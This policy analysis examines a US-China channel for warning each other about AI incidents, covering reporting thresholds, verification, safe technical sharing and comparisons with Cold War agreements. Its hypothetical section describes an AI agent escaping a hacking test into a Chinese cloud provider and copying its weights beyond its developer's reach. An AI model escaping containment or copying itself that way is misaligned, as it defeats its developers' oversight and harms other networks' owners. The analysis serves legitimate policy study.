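It is also unclear whether specialists met for the promised November exchange. The Korea Times interpreted the promise as referring to the leaders' own meeting, and neither Bessent nor Xinhua described a separate session. The leaders agreed to draw up an "action plan" for relations in general, which might eventually include more on AI.

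### What is missing

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. An escaped AI agent is the obvious case, but others are harder to classify. In the summer of 2026, according to the Washington Examiner, the Trump administration pressed Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China. Washington might call that an AI incident, but Beijing would be unlikely to report hacking that it denies. It is also unclear whether the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in widely used cryptography would count, since they threaten both countries' security but no system malfunctioned.

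Another problem with Washington's proposed test, a threat to national security, is that the country where an accident starts would have to judge how badly the accident threatens the other country, and would have every reason to think the threat is small. A list of specific events to report would work better. For example, each government could promise to report any AI agent that enters a network in the other country without authorization, whatever damage it does.

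Neither government has announced which staff will answer the other's messages. Bessent is responsible for the dialogue on the American side and the trade mechanism on the Chinese side, but trade negotiators do not usually trace intrusions or work overnight. If a Chinese official must wait for the party leadership before replying, as may have happened with the defense hotline, an AI agent could do most of its damage before the reply arrives.

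The published texts do not require a government that receives an alert to acknowledge it, help contain the problem or hold off on retaliation. The defense hotline had the same weakness.

**Verification.** Neither text provides for checks on compliance. This matters little for a warning channel but a great deal for a promise about military AI. A satellite cannot show whether a person approved a drone strike. Even an inspector in the control room who saw an officer approve a hundred of a machine's recommendations in an hour might be unable to tell whether the officer had considered any of them.

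### What rivals can share safely

Rivals have shared safety ideas before without improving each other's weapons. In the 1960s the United States deliberately let the Soviet Union learn about permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone without authority from arming a nuclear weapon. The idea could help Moscow stop a rogue officer but not build a better warhead.

Cooperating on AI safety is complicated because the same research often makes a model both safer and more capable. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Ben Bucknall and colleagues (2025) examine the risks that joint research could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival the opportunity to do damage. They conclude that two areas look suitable for cooperation: methods of verifying claims about AI, and shared protocols.

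Both are useful mainly when the other country uses them too. A technique that proves how many chips a data center is running, without revealing what they compute, does not improve a country's models, but it helps a rival believe that country's promises. Methods for making a model follow instructions more reliably are much riskier to share because they would also improve a commercial product or a weapon.

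Applying the same questions to Bessent's list gives mixed results. Developers can describe how they organize testing before release without revealing much, but sharing the tests themselves is riskier. A set of questions that measures whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is also a guide to what that person needs to know. Test results might reveal which company has a model close to a dangerous threshold, and therefore which company to steal from.

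A definition of a frontier model would give away almost nothing, but it would not be neutral. If the two governments defined it by the computing power used in training, some Chinese models would fall outside the definition while American models of similar ability fell inside it, because Chinese developers have fewer good chips and can use distillation to make up for some of the shortage. A definition based on what a model can do would be fairer but harder to apply.

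### An escaped agent

In a hypothetical case, an American company is testing an AI agent's hacking skills when the agent escapes from the test and enters a Chinese cloud provider's servers. The company notices six hours later and tells US officials, who decide to use the channel. The officials could disclose several things.

| Disclosure | How it helps China | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| The agent belongs to an American company, and no government sent it | Makes retaliation less likely | An embarrassing failure, and perhaps evidence for a lawsuit |
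| When it got in, and from which network addresses | Lets engineers find and block it | A little about the company's computer systems |
| Which software flaws it used | Lets engineers close them | Flaws that Chinese hackers could use elsewhere before others fix them |
| What it was trying to do | Helps predict its next move | What the company tests its models for |
| Where the model itself is running | Shows whether the company can switch it off | Possibly, where to find a copy of a leading American model |

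Washington could send the first two within minutes with almost no harm to its security, and they would probably do the most to calm Beijing. It could disclose the software flaws once the software's makers had a fix, though the delay would leave the Chinese provider exposed.

The last item is the difficult one. An agent normally acts remotely while its model runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can cut it off. But if the agent had copied the model's weights onto a Chinese server, the developer could not switch off that copy, and China would need the warning far more. The warning would also tell Chinese officials where to find a valuable model they could take for free. They might promise to delete it, but the Americans could not check. US officials might then prefer to say nothing and have their own hackers delete the copy. If the Chinese caught those hackers, the incident would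 have gone from an accident to a deliberate intrusion.

China could lose less than the United States by issuing a warning. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so an escaped copy would give Americans nothing they could not already download. Beijing's losses would be mainly political.

The warning must also be believable, because a government that had sabotaged a rival could use the channel to blame a runaway agent. A detailed warning is more credible than a vague one, since a state that had planned the intrusion would not want to reveal the addresses and flaws its hackers relied on. An explanation is also easier to believe if it arrives before the victim notices anything than if it follows the damage. But officials would most want to withhold the same details that would make a warning convincing.

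All this assumes that the company tells its government. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that sending a warning does the United States 2 units of harm, and that China's discovering an unannounced intrusion does it 10. Washington should want to send the warning whenever the chance of discovery is above 20 percent. A warning might do the company 4 units of harm through lawsuits and lost customers, and discovery only 5, since much of the harm would fall on relations between the two countries. The company would then want to report the intrusion only if the chance of discovery was above 80 percent. At 50 percent, it would prefer to stay silent even though the government would want a warning. A channel between governments therefore needs a domestic rule in each country that makes companies report quickly.

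### Arguments over whether to talk

American doubts about the talks start with China's record. At the White House in September 2015, Xi said China did not intend to militarize the Spratly Islands. By 2018 it had placed missiles on its artificial islands there. American officials judged that the understanding on commercial hacking from the same visit had also broken down by then. China has also left urgent calls unanswered. A skeptic can reasonably conclude that an agreement without verification would restrain the United States more than China, because American journalists, courts and Congress may expose a breach.

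That is a strong objection to the Shenzhen understanding, because a breach would be invisible and might bring a military advantage, but it is a weaker objection to the incident channel. If Beijing never sends a warning, Washington is no worse off than without the channel. The main danger is that a false explanation delays an American response to real sabotage, and officials can limit this risk by treating each warning as a claim to check.

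Many in China doubt Washington's motives. According to Asia Times (2026), state media and commentators said before the September summit that the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. They also expected more American controls, which came in November. A Chinese official could fairly ask why a government worried about shared dangers would tighten chip limits three days before the leaders met.

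One American argument for the talks might deepen that suspicion. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former US officials said the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This is a sensible answer to Americans who think talking is a favor to Beijing, but it makes the talks sound like intelligence gathering to a reader in Beijing.

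Both countries can learn from the same talks, though, and neither needs them for technical information, since American companies publish long reports on the safety of their models and many Chinese companies publish the models themselves. Neither government can learn from those sources how the other would behave in an emergency, such as who would be in charge or how long a reply would take. Knowing this would make a misreading less likely without helping anyone build a better model.

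In *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026), Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, doesn't expect the talks to end the rivalry, but thinks that continued dialogue could manage shared risks, build technical confidence and keep the competition from causing a crisis. As evidence that views are converging, Xiao cites recent public remarks by the heads of DeepSeek and Z.ai and by Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis on preparing for artificial general intelligence. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, saw the September summit's emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

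### How the record compares with earlier agreements

The US-Soviet naval agreement of 1972 was the most successful agreement between rivals. Both sides feared accidents, the rules were detailed, breaches were visible, and professionals from the two countries met regularly. The US-China agreements on AI meet few of these conditions so far.

| Agreement | Shared fear of accident | Rules on conduct | Can both sides see a breach? | Professional channel in regular use | Record |
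|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, 2024 | Weak | None | Nothing to breach | No, one session | Lapsed |
| Nuclear statement, 2024 | Strong | One rule | No | No | No known breach |
| Dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | Growing | None yet | Only if the victim finds the intrusion | Unclear; attached to trade talks | Too early to judge |
| Military AI understanding, 2026 | Moderate | One rule, in the American account only | No | No | Unconfirmed by Chinese reports |

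The fear of accidents is a more promising basis for agreement than the table suggests. Redden and Saunders thought that China resisted rules on surveillance partly because the United States did most of it. But both countries develop AI agents that could escape, so either government might have to explain an accident. The channel also avoids the problem in RAND's models of the AI race, where each country gains by speeding up while the other holds back. It doesn't require either country to slow down, so there is little to gain by cheating. There is more to gain by breaking the military understanding, because an army might win a battle by letting machines act without waiting for people.

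The lack of regular professional contact is the most serious gap. The trade mechanism meets often and has both leaders' attention, but it ties AI safety to tariffs. In September the leaders extended their trade truce by only two months, and its fate now seems to depend on a fourth meeting, due in Miami in mid-December. If the truce collapsed, the people responsible for the AI channel would also be conducting the trade war.

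The chip limits of November 16 were an early test of the channel. Beijing objected and threatened countermeasures, but Xi met Trump three days later and asked for more coordination on AI safety. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) still expect the curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington to strain relations. Taiwan is probably a greater danger to the channel. China cut off the maritime consultations in 2022 over a visit to the island, and in Shenzhen Xi again warned Trump to avoid "major disruptions" over Taiwan.

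The US and China could test the AI channel daily as a simple precaution, much as operators of the Washington-Moscow hotline exchange test messages every hour. The tests would reveal nothing about either country's models, and a missed reply would expose a dead line before anyone needed it.
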